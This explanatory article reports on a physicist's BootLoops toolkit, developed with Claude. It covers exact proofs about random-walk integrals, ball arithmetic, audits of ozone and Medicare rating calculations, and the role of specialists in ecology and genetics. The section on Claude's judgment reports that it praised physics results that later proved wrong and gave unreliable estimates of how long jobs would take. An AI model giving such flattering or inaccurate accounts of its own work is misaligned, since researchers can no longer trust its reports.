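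where *p*<sub>*n*</sub> is the probability that the walker is back at the start after *n* steps. For example, *p*<sub>2</sub> is (*a*² + *b*² + *c*²)/2, because the second step has to reverse the first. At *w* = 1, the sum is the average number of times the walker is at the starting point, including the beginning. This is about 1.516 when all three directions are equally likely, which means that the walker has a 34 percent chance of ever returning.

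G. N. Watson found the exact value for three equal probabilities in 1939. Mathematicians later found formulas for cases where two of the three are equal. In those cases, *W* is a product of two complete elliptic integrals, possibly with an algebraic factor such as a square root in front. The complete elliptic integral is

*K*(*k*) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>π/2</sup> dθ / √(1 − *k*² sin²θ),

which also gives the exact period of a swinging pendulum. Products of this kind turn up in related problems. *Elliptic integral evaluations of Bessel moments* (2008) describes one that resisted "prolonged and intense efforts to find a proof" until the researchers connected it to a Watson integral. For three different probabilities, nobody had found such a formula or shown that there was none.

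### Proving an equation by creative telescoping

The impossibility proof works by comparing differential equations. The order of an equation is the highest derivative in it, and the lowest-order equation that a function satisfies limits what kind of formula the function can have. Claude therefore needed an equation for *W* and a proof that it was correct.

The method, creative telescoping, is easiest to follow for a walker who can move only forward and backward along a line. The integral is then

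*V*(*w*) = (1/π) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>π</sup> dθ / (*w* − cos θ).

Take the integrand, 1/(*w* − cos θ). Multiply its derivative with respect to *w* by *w*² − 1, then add *w* times the integrand itself. The result is (1 − *w* cos θ)/(*w* − cos θ)², which is also the derivative with respect to θ of −sin θ/(*w* − cos θ). The integral of a derivative depends only on the two endpoints, and sin θ is zero at both 0 and π. The whole expression therefore integrates to zero, so

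(*w*² − 1) d*V*/d*w* + *wV* = 0.

This is an equation of order 1, and its solution is *V* = 1/√(*w*² − 1).

*Creative Telescoping* (2025) calls the operation on *w* the "telescoper" and the operation that produces the θ-derivative the "certificate". Finding them can take a long search, but checking them takes only differentiation. The name "creative telescoping" comes from an account of Roger Apéry's proof that ζ(3) is irrational. The version for integrals is also called differentiating under the integral sign, a technique Richard Feynman promoted.

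For the three-dimensional walk, Claude used Annihilator, the program it had written for Feynman integrals. The program calculated a finite number of return probabilities exactly and found an equation of order 5 that matched them, but the equation might have failed at the next term. Creative telescoping then proved it for all terms. The order-5 operator turns the integrand into a sum of derivatives with respect to the three angles, which integrates to zero.

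### Why no product of two elliptic integrals works

A complete elliptic integral satisfies a differential equation of order 2, so its second derivative is a combination of the function and its first derivative. If *f* and *g* are two such functions, every derivative of *fg* is a combination of the four products *fg*, *f*′*g*, *fg*′ and *f*′*g*′. The product *fg* and its first four derivatives are five expressions made from these four products, so some combination of the five must be zero, which gives an equation for *fg* of order at most 4. *Diagonals of rational functions* (2020) works out examples in which the order is exactly 4. Multiplying *fg* by an algebraic factor does not raise the order.

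| Function | Lowest order |
|---|---|
| Walk along a line | 1 |
| Complete elliptic integral | 2 |
| Hypergeometric function <sub>3</sub>*F*<sub>2</sub> | At most 3 |
| Product of two complete elliptic integrals | At most 4 |
| *W* with three general probabilities | 5 |

The last row needs its own proof, since a function that satisfies an equation of order 5 might also satisfy a simpler one. If *W* did, the order-5 equation would split into lower-order factors, much as a polynomial can. Schwartz reports that the equation does not split for general probabilities, and that Annihilator proved no lower order is possible. *W* therefore can't be a product of two complete elliptic integrals, which would satisfy an equation of order 4. The same reasoning excludes <sub>3</sub>*F*<sub>2</sub>, a power series that mathematicians often try in problems like this.

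The order alone does not exclude a sum of several such products, because a sum can satisfy an equation of higher order. To exclude sums, Schwartz uses the differential Galois group, which describes how an equation's solutions can mix while preserving every algebraic relation between them. For *W*, this is SO(5), the group of all rotations of five-dimensional space. Functions built from solutions of second-order equations have groups built from smaller pieces, and SO(5) does not break up into such pieces, so no formula made from these functions can equal *W*.

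The crossed light-by-light box presents a different obstacle because its differential equation requires a function that no combination of polylogarithms in the expected letters can equal.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to *W* as a function of *w* when the three probabilities are general, so the formulas for two equal probabilities remain correct. A single value of *W* can have a closed form even when the function has none of the excluded kind. For example, Schwartz mentions one specially constructed set of rates where the integral can be written with the gamma function (which extends factorials to fractions) at multiples of 1/16. The theorem also doesn't rule out formulas that use functions from higher-order equations. For general probabilities, *W* is a period of a K3 surface, like some of the harder Feynman integrals. The order-5 equation can still give the value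 of *W* to many digits.

A reader with the operator and the certificate could confirm the order-5 equation by differentiation, without using Claude or trusting its code. Confirming that the equation can't be split requires a separate calculation. The overview paper prints neither the operator nor the certificate. It refers to a paper by Noam Elkies, Thomas Grimm and Schwartz, *The anisotropic Watson integral*, which was still in preparation in October 2026 and does not appear to have come out by early December.

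In the meantime, mathematicians can test the claim by choosing three different probabilities, such as 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, calculating several hundred return probabilities as exact fractions, and searching for an equation of order 4 with their own software. Finding an equation for one choice might only mean that they had chosen a special case, but finding equations for several unrelated choices would cast serious doubt on the theorem.

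## Computing with guaranteed digits and auditing published numbers

The return probabilities of a random walk are exact fractions, but most scientific calculations involve square roots, exponentials or logarithms, whose decimals usually never end. BootLoops handles the resulting rounding errors with ball arithmetic, which carries a proven bound on the error through every step. Ball arithmetic and exact fractions also make it possible to check numbers that others have published.

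### Muller's recurrence

Schwartz illustrates the danger of rounding with Muller's recurrence, a standard example in numerical analysis. It starts from *x*<sub>0</sub> = 2 and *x*<sub>1</sub> = −4, and each later term comes from the two before it:

*x*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = 111 − 1130/*x*<sub>*n*</sub> + 3000/(*x*<sub>*n*</sub> *x*<sub>*n*−1</sub>).

The next three terms are 18.5, about 9.38 and about 7.80, and the sequence converges to 6. The exact value of *x*<sub>100</sub> is a 79-digit whole number divided by a 78-digit one, or about 6.0000000161, but a program that works with sixteen digits returns 100.

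The exact solution shows where the 100 comes from:

*x*<sub>*n*</sub> = (3 × 6<sup>*n*+1</sup> − 4 × 5<sup>*n*+1</sup>) / (3 × 6<sup>*n*</sup> − 4 × 5<sup>*n*</sup>).

Most other starting values would add a multiple of 100<sup>*n*+1</sup> to the top and the same multiple of 100<sup>*n*</sup> to the bottom. For 2 and −4 the multiple is zero, but a rounding error acts like a tiny change in the starting values and makes it slightly nonzero. The new terms then grow about seventeen times as fast as the others at each step, so they soon outweigh them and the ratio approaches 100.

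The output gives no sign of this. Repeating the calculation with 50 digits gives 100 again, so two precisions agree on a wrong answer. The result settles near 6 only with more than about 120 digits. Several BootLoops tests require agreement at two working precisions, and this example shows why such agreement alone does not prove a result correct.

### Arithmetic with balls

A ball, written *m* ± *r*, stands for all the numbers from *m* − *r* to *m* + *r*. When a program operates on two balls, the ball it returns must contain the result for every choice of one number from each. For example, (2 ± 0.1) × (3 ± 0.1) is 6 ± 0.51, which contains both the smallest possible product, 5.51, and the largest, 6.51.

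The program always rounds the radius up, so the true value stays inside the ball however long the calculation is. The number of guaranteed digits is log<sub>10</sub>(|*m*|/*r*), which is four for the ball 6 ± 0.0006.

Ball arithmetic needs few extra computing resources because only a ball's midpoint is stored at full precision. Traditional intervals store both endpoints at full precision, so they need about twice the resources of ordinary arithmetic, according to the *Feature overview* in the documentation for FLINT, a library for high-precision arithmetic. The alternative is to work out the error by hand, which the overview describes as slow and prone to bugs.

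In Muller's recurrence the two starting values are exact, so their radius is zero. Rounding soon makes the radius positive, and it grows until the ball for one of the terms contains zero. The next step divides by that term, and dividing by a number near zero can give a result of any size. No finite radius would be safe, so the radius becomes infinite. At both 16 and 50 digits, the program ends with 100 ± ∞. The midpoint is as wrong as before, but the infinite radius shows that none of its digits is reliable. At 300 digits, the answer is 6.0000000160995649 with a radius of 3 × 10<sup>−146</sup>.

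The radius is often much larger than the real error, so a large radius is not evidence that the midpoint is wrong. At 50 digits, the midpoint for *x*<sub>30</sub> is correct to fourteen decimal places, but its radius is 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, which guarantees only about six digits.

### Raising the precision or refusing to answer

Baller, the BootLoops program for ball arithmetic, lets the user ask for a number of digits instead of choosing a working precision. It repeats the calculation with more working digits until the radius is small enough. When Schwartz asked it for sixteen digits of *x*<sub>100</sub>, it went from 30 working digits to 240 before it certified the answer. If Baller can't guarantee the digits, it returns a refusal with the name of the failed test.

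A program like this needs a way to stop, because some requests can never succeed. For example, √2 × √3 − √6 is exactly zero, so more precision makes the ball around zero smaller but never produces a first nonzero digit for the program to certify. In the thesis *An Interval Arithmetic for Robust Error Estimation*, Flatt (2022) notes that some inputs send interval programs into an infinite loop.

More precision also can't make up for uncertain data. Suppose the second starting value in Muller's recurrence were a measurement, −4 ± 10<sup>−20</sup>. A hundred steps would magnify that uncertainty by a factor of about 10<sup>120</sup>. Since *x*<sub>100</sub> could then be almost anything, a refusal would be the correct answer.

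As with the other programs, the guarantee covers only the formula that Claude entered, including any typing errors.

### Bounds that are correct but too wide

The most common failure in statistical work is a ball that contains the true value but is far too wide to use. It happens when the same uncertain quantity appears several times in a formula, because ball arithmetic treats each appearance as if it could vary separately. If *x* is 1 ± 0.1, for example, *x* − *x* comes out as 0 ± 0.2 instead of 0.

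The coin from the section on Bayesian evidence shows how this affects a likelihood, the probability of the data for given parameter values. The probability of eight heads and two tails, in a particular order, is *x*<sup>8</sup>(1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup>. Suppose *x* lies between 0.79 and 0.81. As *x* rises, the first factor grows and the second shrinks. These changes almost cancel, so the probability stays between 0.00669 and 0.00671. But if each factor is bounded separately, the upper bound combines the largest values of both, even though no single *x* gives both. The bounds then run from 0.0055 to 0.0082, a range more than a hundred times too wide.

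A real likelihood can have hundreds of factors, and the excess builds up with each one. In one case Schwartz describes, the ball was 10<sup>22</sup> wide, although the likelihood's true sensitivity to the shared parameter was only a few hundred. Extra working digits don't help here, because rounding doesn't cause the width.

The remedy is to write each factor as a Taylor series, a sum of powers of the parameter's distance from a central value, and to multiply the series before putting in any range. For the coin, let *x* = 0.8 + *h*, where *h* is between −0.01 and 0.01. Then

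- *x*<sup>8</sup> = 0.8<sup>8</sup> (1 + 10*h* + 43.75*h*² + …)
- (1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup> = 0.2<sup>2</sup> (1 − 10*h* + 25*h*²)

In the product, 10*h* and −10*h* cancel exactly, which leaves 0.00671 × (1 − 31.25*h*² + …). The *h*² term lowers the result by at most about 0.3 percent. The later terms total less than 0.01 percent, and the program adds a proven bound on them to the radius. The final range is nearly as narrow as the true one.

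This is a classical method, and BootLoops implements it in a routine called ERAS ("exact remainder-aware series"). Claude first used it on linguistic data, and later on mixture models and population genetics. The routine comes with a set of test problems, and anyone who adapts it has to reproduce their known answers. The method works best when the parameter's range is narrow, since the neglected terms can be large over a wide one.

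### What balls can and cannot prove

If two balls do not overlap, the program has proved which of the numbers inside them is larger. If they overlap, it cannot determine whether the numbers are equal or slightly different. For example, √2 × √3 − √6 is exactly zero, but a ball around it also contains nonzero numbers, however small its radius. For equalities, Schwartz relies on exact fractions, or on an integer relation that he then proves or checks to at least thirty digits.

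The one useful exception is a number already known to be whole. In the two-species example from the section on evidence, 768 times the evidence had to be a whole number. A ball such as 27.1 ± 0.3 would prove that this number is 27, because the ball contains no other whole number.

Balls can also prove that an equation has a solution. The Krawczyk test does this for a chosen range, or for a "box" of ranges when there are several unknowns. Take *f*(*x*) = *x*² − 2 on the range 1.4 ± 0.1. The test uses a number *Y* close to 1 divided by the slope of *f*, here 0.36, and follows what happens to the range when each *x* becomes *x* − *Y f*(*x*):

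1. The midpoint, 1.4, moves to 1.4 + 0.36 × 0.04, which is 1.4144.
2. The slope of *f* is between 2.6 and 3.0 on this range, so the slope of *x* − *Y f*(*x*) is at most 0.08 in size. Other points therefore end up within 0.08 × 0.1, or 0.008, of the new midpoint.
3. The new range, 1.4144 ± 0.008, lies entirely inside the old one.

Every point moves to somewhere inside the range, and distances between points shrink by a factor of more than ten, so exactly one point stays where it is. At that point *Y f*(*x*) is zero, so *f*(*x*) is zero too. The range therefore contains exactly one solution, √2.

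With several unknowns, *Y* becomes a matrix. A poor choice of *Y* can make the test fail but can't make it pass wrongly. If *Y* were 1 in this example, the new range would be 1.44 ± 0.2, which extends beyond the old one, so the test would be inconclusive. The test also doesn't rule out solutions outside the box, such as −√2 for *x*² = 2.

### Cells, alleles and ancient oxygen

A companion paper by Schwartz and the geochemist David Johnston applies the Krawczyk test to a minimal model of the ocean and atmosphere. The paper is about the Great Oxidation, when oxygen first built up in Earth's air more than two billion years ago. An ordinary program first finds an equilibrium, a state in which the amounts in the model no longer change. The test then proves that the equations have exactly one equilibrium in the box around that point. Geologists would have to judge how well such a simple model describes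 the early Earth.

Ball arithmetic also bounds the likelihood in a problem from cell biology. Cells often make RNA, the working copy of a gene, in short bursts with long gaps between them. Biologists count the RNA molecules in many individual cells and use the counts to estimate the frequency and size of the bursts. The likelihood is a product of hundreds of factors, and standard programs give no bound on the accumulated rounding error.

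For some calculations in population genetics, BootLoops uses exact fractions instead. Suppose biologists read the same stretch of DNA on ten chromosomes. They can count how many variants appear on one of the ten, how many on two, and so on. This list of counts is the site-frequency spectrum. Natural selection changes its shape because harmful variants tend to stay rare. Biologists therefore use the spectrum to estimate how harmful or helpful mutations are.

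According to Schwartz, when selection is strong and the sample is large, floating-point arithmetic can't evaluate the spectrum that standard theory predicts. The programs biologists use for these estimates, including polyDFE, dadi and fastDFE, all use floating point. The exact spectra could show where each program stops being accurate, which would help biologists more than a general warning about rounding. The overview paper leaves any such limits, and any findings about RNA bursts or ancient oxygen, to the companion papers.

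### How an audit works

An audit starts from a published number, the published data behind it, and the rule for calculating the number from the data. A program called Recount repeats each step of the arithmetic in exact fractions, so a disagreement can't come from the auditor's rounding. Schwartz reports one of four verdicts. The illustrations in the table, which are not from the overview paper, concern an agency that averages three yearly values and publishes the whole number 70.

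| Verdict | What the agency published besides the 70 |
|---|---|
| The published inputs reproduce the number | The values 71, 70 and 71, and a rule to average them and drop the decimals |
| The number follows only under an unstated convention | The same three values, but nothing about whether to round or drop the decimals |
| The published information does not determine the number | The full rule, but only two of the three values |
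| Nobody can examine the number | Nothing |

None of the four verdicts is simply "wrong". When Recount's answer differs from the published one, Schwartz states which criterion he applied, where the two calculations diverge, and by how much, so that others can reproduce the difference. For example, if the agency in the first row had published 71, he would report a difference of 1 at the last step.

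Exact fractions matter most when a rule truncates numbers, dropping digits instead of rounding. In the usual floating-point format, (0.1 + 0.7) × 10 comes out slightly below 8, so truncating it to a whole number gives 7. Ball arithmetic can't determine the result, because any ball around 8 contains some numbers that truncate to 7 and some that truncate to 8. With fractions, the product is exactly 8 and truncates to 8.

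If Claude has misread the rule, Recount can still repeat the wrong procedure exactly. A planted control would not reveal the misreading, so someone has to compare the code with the official text.

### The ozone limit

US law limits ozone in outdoor air to 0.070 parts per million, or 70 parts per billion, as set out in eCFR's *§ 50.19 National primary and secondary ambient air quality standards for ozone*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. The procedure for deciding whether a monitoring site meets the limit is in eCFR's *Appendix U to Part 50*. In parts per billion, the steps are:

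1. Truncate each hourly reading to a whole number.
2. Average the readings over every period of eight consecutive hours, and truncate again.
3. For each day, take the highest of the seventeen averages that begin between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m.
4. For each year, take the fourth-highest of these daily figures.
5. Average the figures for three consecutive years and truncate a third time.

The result is the site's "design value", and the site meets the standard if it is 70 or less.

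Suppose a site's yearly figures are 71, 70 and 71. Their average is 70.67, which truncates to 70, so the site meets the standard. Rounding would give 71, and the site would fail. In the regulation's own worked example, yearly figures of 69, 62 and 66 average 65.67, which truncates to 65, but that site would also pass with rounding.

Whether the last step truncates or rounds affects the outcome only when the yearly figures, which are whole numbers, add up to exactly 212. A site attains under truncation if the total is 212 or less, and under rounding if it is 211 or less.

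The earlier truncations can also lower the yearly figures. The hourly step removes less than 1 part per billion, the eight-hour step at most 7/8, and the last step at most 2/3. Altogether, truncation can lower a site's result by up to about 2.5 parts per billion, though a little over 1 would be more typical. Rounding instead of truncating at every step could therefore change the status of more sites than rounding only at the last step. Counting these sites requires the hourly data, so Schwartz repeats the whole calculation from the public monitoring records.

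A site that attains because of truncation is following the law as written, and the regulation leaves little doubt that this is intended. Under an eCFR rule for periods with missing readings, an eight-hour average counts as above the limit when the readings add up to more than 567 parts per billion. A total of exactly 567 does not meet that test, even though its average is 70.875, which is above 70 before truncation. An arithmetical discrepancy would exist only if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a design value that its own steps did not produce. Whether a health standard should ignore these fractions is a policy question.

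An auditor also needs more than the readings. Officials can exclude hours affected by exceptional events, and they have to approve some claims about missing days. A design value above the limit of 70 always counts, but a value of 70 or less counts only if the site has valid data for at least 90 percent of the ozone season on average and at least 75 percent in each year. An auditor who missed an official exclusion could get a different design value from the agency's even if neither made an arithmetic mistake.

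### Medicare's cut points

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, rates private health and drug plans from one to five stars. Each plan gets a score on many measures, and the boundaries between star levels are called cut points. Schwartz describes them as the boundaries that make the scores within each group as similar as possible, by minimising the sum of the squared differences between each score and its group's average.

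For example, if the scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and 9 are divided into two groups, there are only four candidates for the best division, because the ranges of the best groups never overlap.

| Lower group | Upper group | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 8, 9 | 32.75 |
| 1, 2 | 4, 8, 9 | 14.5 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8, 9 | 31/6, about 5.17 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 9 | 28.75 |

The exact minimum is 31/6. K-means, a common shortcut, may not reach it. It starts with two centres, assigns each score to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. If the centres start at 1 and 2, the first round gives the groups in the top row of the table, the second gives those in the next row, and the third reaches the minimum. A program that stops after one round would report a much worse division. An undated web page, *cms star ratings*, describes this mistake in an earlier Medicare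 rating, where the software ran only one round and its results depended on the order of the data.

There are about 2.6 billion ways to place the four cut points that divide 500 plans into five groups, but a program doesn't have to try each one. The best division of the first 300 scores into three groups, for example, is the same wherever the later cut points go, so the program works it out once and reuses it. The statistician Walter Fisher published this use of dynamic programming in 1958. The method needs fewer than half a million comparisons and always finds the minimum.

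The official rule is more complicated than this criterion. eCFR's *§ 423.186 Calculation of Star Ratings*, which covers drug plans, supports Schwartz's description by stating that the method minimises differences within the star categories. But it also requires the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, to remove extreme scores, apply hierarchical clustering with "mean resampling", and then apply a "guardrail" that limits how far a cut point can move in a year, usually to five percentage points. Measures based on a patient survey follow a different procedure. The legal reference site FindLaw reproduces a parallel rule for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to standard Medicare.

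Hierarchical clustering starts with every score in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. A common version always chooses the merger that adds least to the sum of squares. It finds the minimum for the scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and 9, but not for 1, 3, 4 and 6. There it joins 3 and 4 first, cannot separate them later, and ends with a sum of 14/3. The best division, {1, 3} and {4, 6}, has a sum of 4.

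Resampling can move a cut point away from the exact minimum even when every clustering is perfect. Under the regulation's definition, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the agency divides the scores at random into ten equal parts, runs the clustering ten times with a different part left out each time, and averages the results. A version for five scores could leave out one score at a time. If the cut point is the lowest score in the upper group, the five results are 8, 8, 8, 9 and 8, which average 8.2. A plan that scored 8 would then fall into the lower group, although it belongs to the upper group in the exact solution.

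A published cut point can therefore differ from the exact minimum without an arithmetic error. To find an error, an auditor would have to follow the prescribed steps and get a different cut point. The auditor may need the agency's random division of the scores to do this, since another division could give a slightly different average. Without it, the auditor might have to conclude that the published information doesn't determine the cut point.

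The Medicare and ozone results are in two companion papers, *Stars misaligned* and *How truncation and rounding affect attainment of the U.S. ozone standard*, rather than in Schwartz's overview paper. The first title suggests that some published cut points differ from the exact minimum. As of early December 2026, neither CMS nor the EPA appears to have replied to the companion papers, and no outside specialist appears to have published an assessment.

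Insurers have challenged the star ratings in court for other reasons, in lawsuits unconnected to BootLoops. Justia's *SCAN HEALTH PLAN v. DEPARTMENT OF HEALTH AND HUMAN SERVICES et al* records a dispute that involved the guardrail. In June 2026, CMS recalculated that year's ratings after losing a lawsuit to the insurer Clover Health, and it let plans keep the new rating if it was higher. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *CMS recalculates Medicare Advantage stars after Clover lawsuit loss*, reports that average ratings hardly changed except at Clover. The following month, SCAN and another insurer, Alignment, sued because CMS had refused to apply the method it used for Clover to the whole industry, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *‘The system is undeniably broken’*. The two sides in these cases disagree about which method CMS should use, and a more exact calculation can't settle that.

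If the prescribed method often produces groups whose scores are less alike than they could be, an exact minimum could still support an argument for switching to dynamic programming. But CMS introduced the guardrail to make cut points more predictable, and with an exact minimum, a small change in one score can move a cut point a lot. For the scores 1, 2.9 and 5, the best upper group contains only the 5. If the middle score rises to 3.1, it joins the upper group, and the cut point drops from 5 to 3.1.

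## Choosing the question with an expert in the field

A calculation can be exact and still answer a question nobody in the field is asking. BootLoops has tests for wrong formulas, missing cases and rounding errors, but no program can test whether a result matters. This was a recurring problem when Schwartz took the toolkit outside physics, where he had to rely on specialists to tell him which of Claude's correct results mattered.

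### Why Claude's own judgement was little help

According to Zinner, Claude favoured old, highly cited debates. A likely reason is that citations are easy to find in the literature, but evidence that researchers have lost interest is scarce. Researchers seldom publish a paper to say they no longer care about a question, and later papers still cite the old debate in their introductions.

Schwartz could recognise Claude's false breakthroughs in physics himself. In other fields the mathematics was usually correct, but to judge the results he would have needed to know what specialists had already established and what they still wanted to learn. DeepTech深科技 reports that he could do little except nod. He couldn't rely on Claude's praise, because Claude had also praised the physics results that turned out to be wrong.

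A much larger experiment found a similar weakness. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, summarises a twelve-week experiment in which 936 AI agents in 35 laboratories produced 936 studies. Raters compared these with recent preprints by people, without knowing which were which, and scored the agents' work higher for rigour but lower for novelty and significance. The agents did not use BootLoops, so the result supports Schwartz's observation only as a general pattern.

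### Hubbell's neutral theory

The clearest example from BootLoops concerns the forest on Barro Colorado Island, in the Panama Canal. In 1982, ecologists counted 296 species of trees and shrubs in a 50-hectare study plot there. This variety is puzzling because one might expect the strongest competitors to crowd out the rest.

Wennekes, Rosindell and Etienne (2012), in *The Neutral—Niche Debate*, describe two seemingly opposed explanations. Niche theory attributes the variety to differences between species. One might grow best in shade, for example, and another in the gaps that fallen trees leave. Neutral theory explains much of the variety without using these differences. The ecologist Stephen Hubbell set it out in a book in 2001. In its basic form, the forest changes as follows:

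1. A tree dies. Every tree is equally likely to be the one, whatever its species.
2. With a small probability *m*, a seed from the surrounding region takes its place. Otherwise, the new tree is the offspring of a randomly chosen tree in the plot.
3. Now and then a new species arises in the region, which makes up for the species that die out by chance.

In neutral theory, species become common through luck alone, a process called ecological drift. Morrow notes in *Neutral and Niche Theory in Community Ecology* that critics often call the theory unrealistic. Its defenders can reply that a simple model may still predict the overall pattern correctly.

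### Etienne's formula

An ecologist testing the theory against a census needs the probability that drift would produce the observed number of trees of each species. Rampal Etienne published a formula for this probability in 2005. It depends on the number of trees and on two unknowns: θ, which measures the diversity of the region, and *I*, which measures immigration and increases with *m*.

Two trees are enough to show how it works. Traced back through their ancestors, they may both descend from one immigrant seed, which has probability 1/(1 + *I*). They then belong to the same species. If they descend from different immigrants, the probability that these were of the same species is 1/(1 + θ). The total probability of a match is therefore

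1/(1 + *I*) + *I*/(1 + *I*) × 1/(1 + θ).

If *I* is 9 and θ is 4, this equals 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.28. More diversity or more immigration makes a match less likely.

A full census is harder because nobody knows how many immigrants each species descends from. Three trees of one species could have one, two or three immigrant ancestors, and a thousand trees could have up to a thousand. Etienne's formula adds up these possibilities. For a species with 1,000 trees, some of the whole numbers in the calculation have more than 2,500 digits, while the usual floating-point format can't store a number with more than 309 digits. Schwartz's overview paper notes that the probability also follows an exact recurrence in the counts, like the evidence for a coin or a tree of species, although ecologists usually estimate it by simulation.

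According to Zinner, the computation was too heavy to carry out at scale, and ecologists had other ways to investigate the theory. DeepTech深科技 overstates this when it reports that nobody had solved the equation for large real datasets in twenty years. Ecologists had already used an exact expression for this probability in research on tropical forests, and *Species abundance, urn models, and neutrality* (2024) provides exact formulas for three neutral models and applies neutral predictions to large regional samples.

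### A forest that changes too quickly

Claude applied the calculation to the census data from Barro Colorado Island. Zinner reports that the island's species composition was changing 4.5 times as fast as drift alone would allow.

This is a more demanding test than comparing the theory with a single census. Species can differ in ways that matter and still produce counts that look neutral, but drift limits how quickly those counts are likely to change. Suppose a plot has 20,000 trees, of which 1,000 belong to one species. Between two censuses, 2,000 trees die one at a time, and each time the offspring of a random tree in the plot takes the dead tree's place. The species is as likely to gain trees as to lose them, and its count typically changes by only about 14.

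If real changes were 4.5 times as large, this species would typically gain or lose about 60 trees. Statisticians often compare squared changes instead, because independent sources of variation then add up. If the ratio is of that kind, the typical gain or loss would be about 30 trees. Neither Zinner nor DeepTech深科技 specifies which comparison Schwartz made. Either result would be strong evidence against pure drift if many species showed it, but it would not identify the cause. A drought that killed some species more than others could speed up the changes, and so could disease or competition for light.

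### The shrug and the better question

Schwartz was excited by the result and took it to James O'Dwyer, a plant biologist at the University of Illinois who specialises in neutral theory. As Zinner retells it, O'Dwyer admired the technical work but predicted that the finding would "be met with a shrug by many ecologists", who already knew from less precise evidence that drift alone could not explain a real forest.

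The published record supports that prediction. Robert Ricklefs and Susanne Renner called the findings of their article in *Science* "a nail in the coffin" of neutral theory (University of Missouri–St. Louis, 2012). Data from Barro Colorado Island also suggest that the rates at which trees die and new ones appear vary widely between species. Claude's ratio quantified something most specialists had accepted.

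O'Dwyer then proposed another use for the calculation, which was to subtract the neutral prediction from the data and study the remainder. This contains the effects of natural selection, competition and differences between species. Drift accounts for about 22 percent of the total if the 4.5 is a ratio of squared changes, but only about 5 percent if it is a ratio of typical changes.

The idea continued O'Dwyer's earlier research. University of Illinois (2016) summarised a paper he co-wrote that compared neutral theory to the ideal gas law, which describes gases well in general but needs more specific laws at low temperatures or high pressures. *Cross-scale neutral ecology and the maintenance of biodiversity*, by O'Dwyer and Cornell, had already discussed using species counts to determine which non-neutral processes a forest requires. A language model could therefore have read the better question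 in print, but in Schwartz's account it was O'Dwyer who raised it.

Rosindell, Hubbell and colleagues argue in *The case for ecological neutral theory* (2012) that neutral theory can't serve as a null hypothesis and an approximation at the same time. Claude's first result used it as a null hypothesis, a simple assumption to test and reject, whereas O'Dwyer's proposal uses it as an approximation, a baseline that describes part of the truth. If an ecologist chooses θ and *I* to fit the same forest, those values may already include some of the effects of real differences between species, and subtracting the baseline will then leave too small a remainder.

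Schwartz, O'Dwyer and Claude then built a minimal model of the life histories of trees, which again fits O'Dwyer's interests. Quanta Magazine's *The Key to Species Diversity May Be in Their Similarities* (2023) describes research showing that close competitors can coexist with certain combinations of traits such as lifespan and number of offspring. DeepTech深科技 reports that the new model agrees well with the measurements from Panama and that the team is extending it to other forests. The other forests are the better test, since a model developed on one plot may match it partly because its builders adjusted it to fit.

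Schwartz's overview paper gives neither the ratio nor the life-history model. It mentions neutral ecology only briefly, lists O'Dwyer in its acknowledgments, and cites no manuscript on the forest. According to Zinner, all 36 of the project's manuscripts, including this one, are still being explored and verified.

### A similar change of direction in genetics

According to DeepTech深科技, the population genetics project went much the same way. Claude found an exact solution to a 1992 formula for how natural selection affects rare mutations. It applied the solution to gnomAD, a public database with the protein-coding DNA of about 730,000 people, and presented the outcome as a major result. Schwartz was unsure and wrote to three biologists before Michael Desai, a colleague at Harvard, joined the project.

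Desai approved of the mathematics but thought the question had limited scientific value. He suggested measuring how often pairs of neighbouring mutations on the same chromosome occur together. Claude analysed 5.7 billion such pairs in the genomes of 113 people from the Gambia. Gene conversion could explain about 95 percent of the data's departure from the standard model of ancestry. In gene conversion, a cell copies a short stretch of DNA from one chromosome of a pair onto the other, which can separate two neighbouring mutations while leaving more distant parts of the chromosome unchanged.

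DeepTech深科技 adds that almost all earlier statistical work of this type had ignored gene conversion. Geneticists have known for decades that gene conversion affects neighbouring mutations, and some of their models include it, so the novelty probably lies in the size of the effect. The overview paper cites only the companion paper that Schwartz and Desai co-authored on the original formula, so its references lead readers to the question Desai considered less interesting.

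### What the people contributed

Schwartz set the targets and decided what would count as an answer, but in ecology and genetics this was not enough to make the answers useful. O'Dwyer and Desai recognised what researchers in their fields already knew, which required knowing those researchers as well as the published data. They then redirected the work, which is a separate skill, because a referee can easily call a result unsurprising without having a better question.

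Schwartz also had to judge whether a calculation was getting anywhere. Zinner reports that Claude's estimates of how long a job would take were unreliable. Over the course of the projects, Schwartz developed his own sense of when to let Claude continue and when to push it to find a better method. He needed that judgment because exact methods can suddenly become impractical. Adding one species to an evolutionary tree, for example, can multiply the number of terms by ten thousand, and waiting longer will not help if the method is wrong for the problem.

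In the ecology project, Schwartz joked that he had become a "Claude operator" who translated the model's formulas for O'Dwyer. This let each person work from what he knew, but if Claude's code contained a false biological assumption, Schwartz might not recognise it as false and O'Dwyer might never see it. Schwartz would therefore have to explain the assumptions to O'Dwyer as well as the results.

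People also remain responsible for the finished work. Schwartz accepts responsibility for the overview paper and the package, and whoever signed a companion paper is responsible for it.

### Who signed the companion papers

The overview paper cites seventeen companion papers and one more in preparation. Seven of these eighteen have specialists as coauthors with Schwartz, and he is the sole author of the other eleven. Five of those eleven are about Feynman integrals or numerical tools, which are close to his own expertise, and the table leaves them out.

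| Subject | Signed with Schwartz | Relevant expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary trees (two papers) | Scott Edwards and Paul Lewis | Evolutionary biology |
| Mixed populations | Subhabrata Sen | Statistics |
| Bursts of RNA production | Martin Hemberg | Computational biology |
| Natural selection on mutations | Michael Desai | Population genetics |
| The Great Oxidation | David Johnston | Geochemistry |
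| Anisotropic Watson integral (in preparation) | Noam Elkies and Thomas Grimm | Number theory and string theory |
| Medicare star ratings | Nobody | Health policy |
| Ozone standard | Nobody | Air-quality regulation |
| Clinical trials | Nobody | Biostatistics |
| Shared authorship | Nobody | Literary and biblical scholarship |
| Voynich manuscript | Nobody | Medieval manuscripts |
| String flux vacua | Nobody | String theory |

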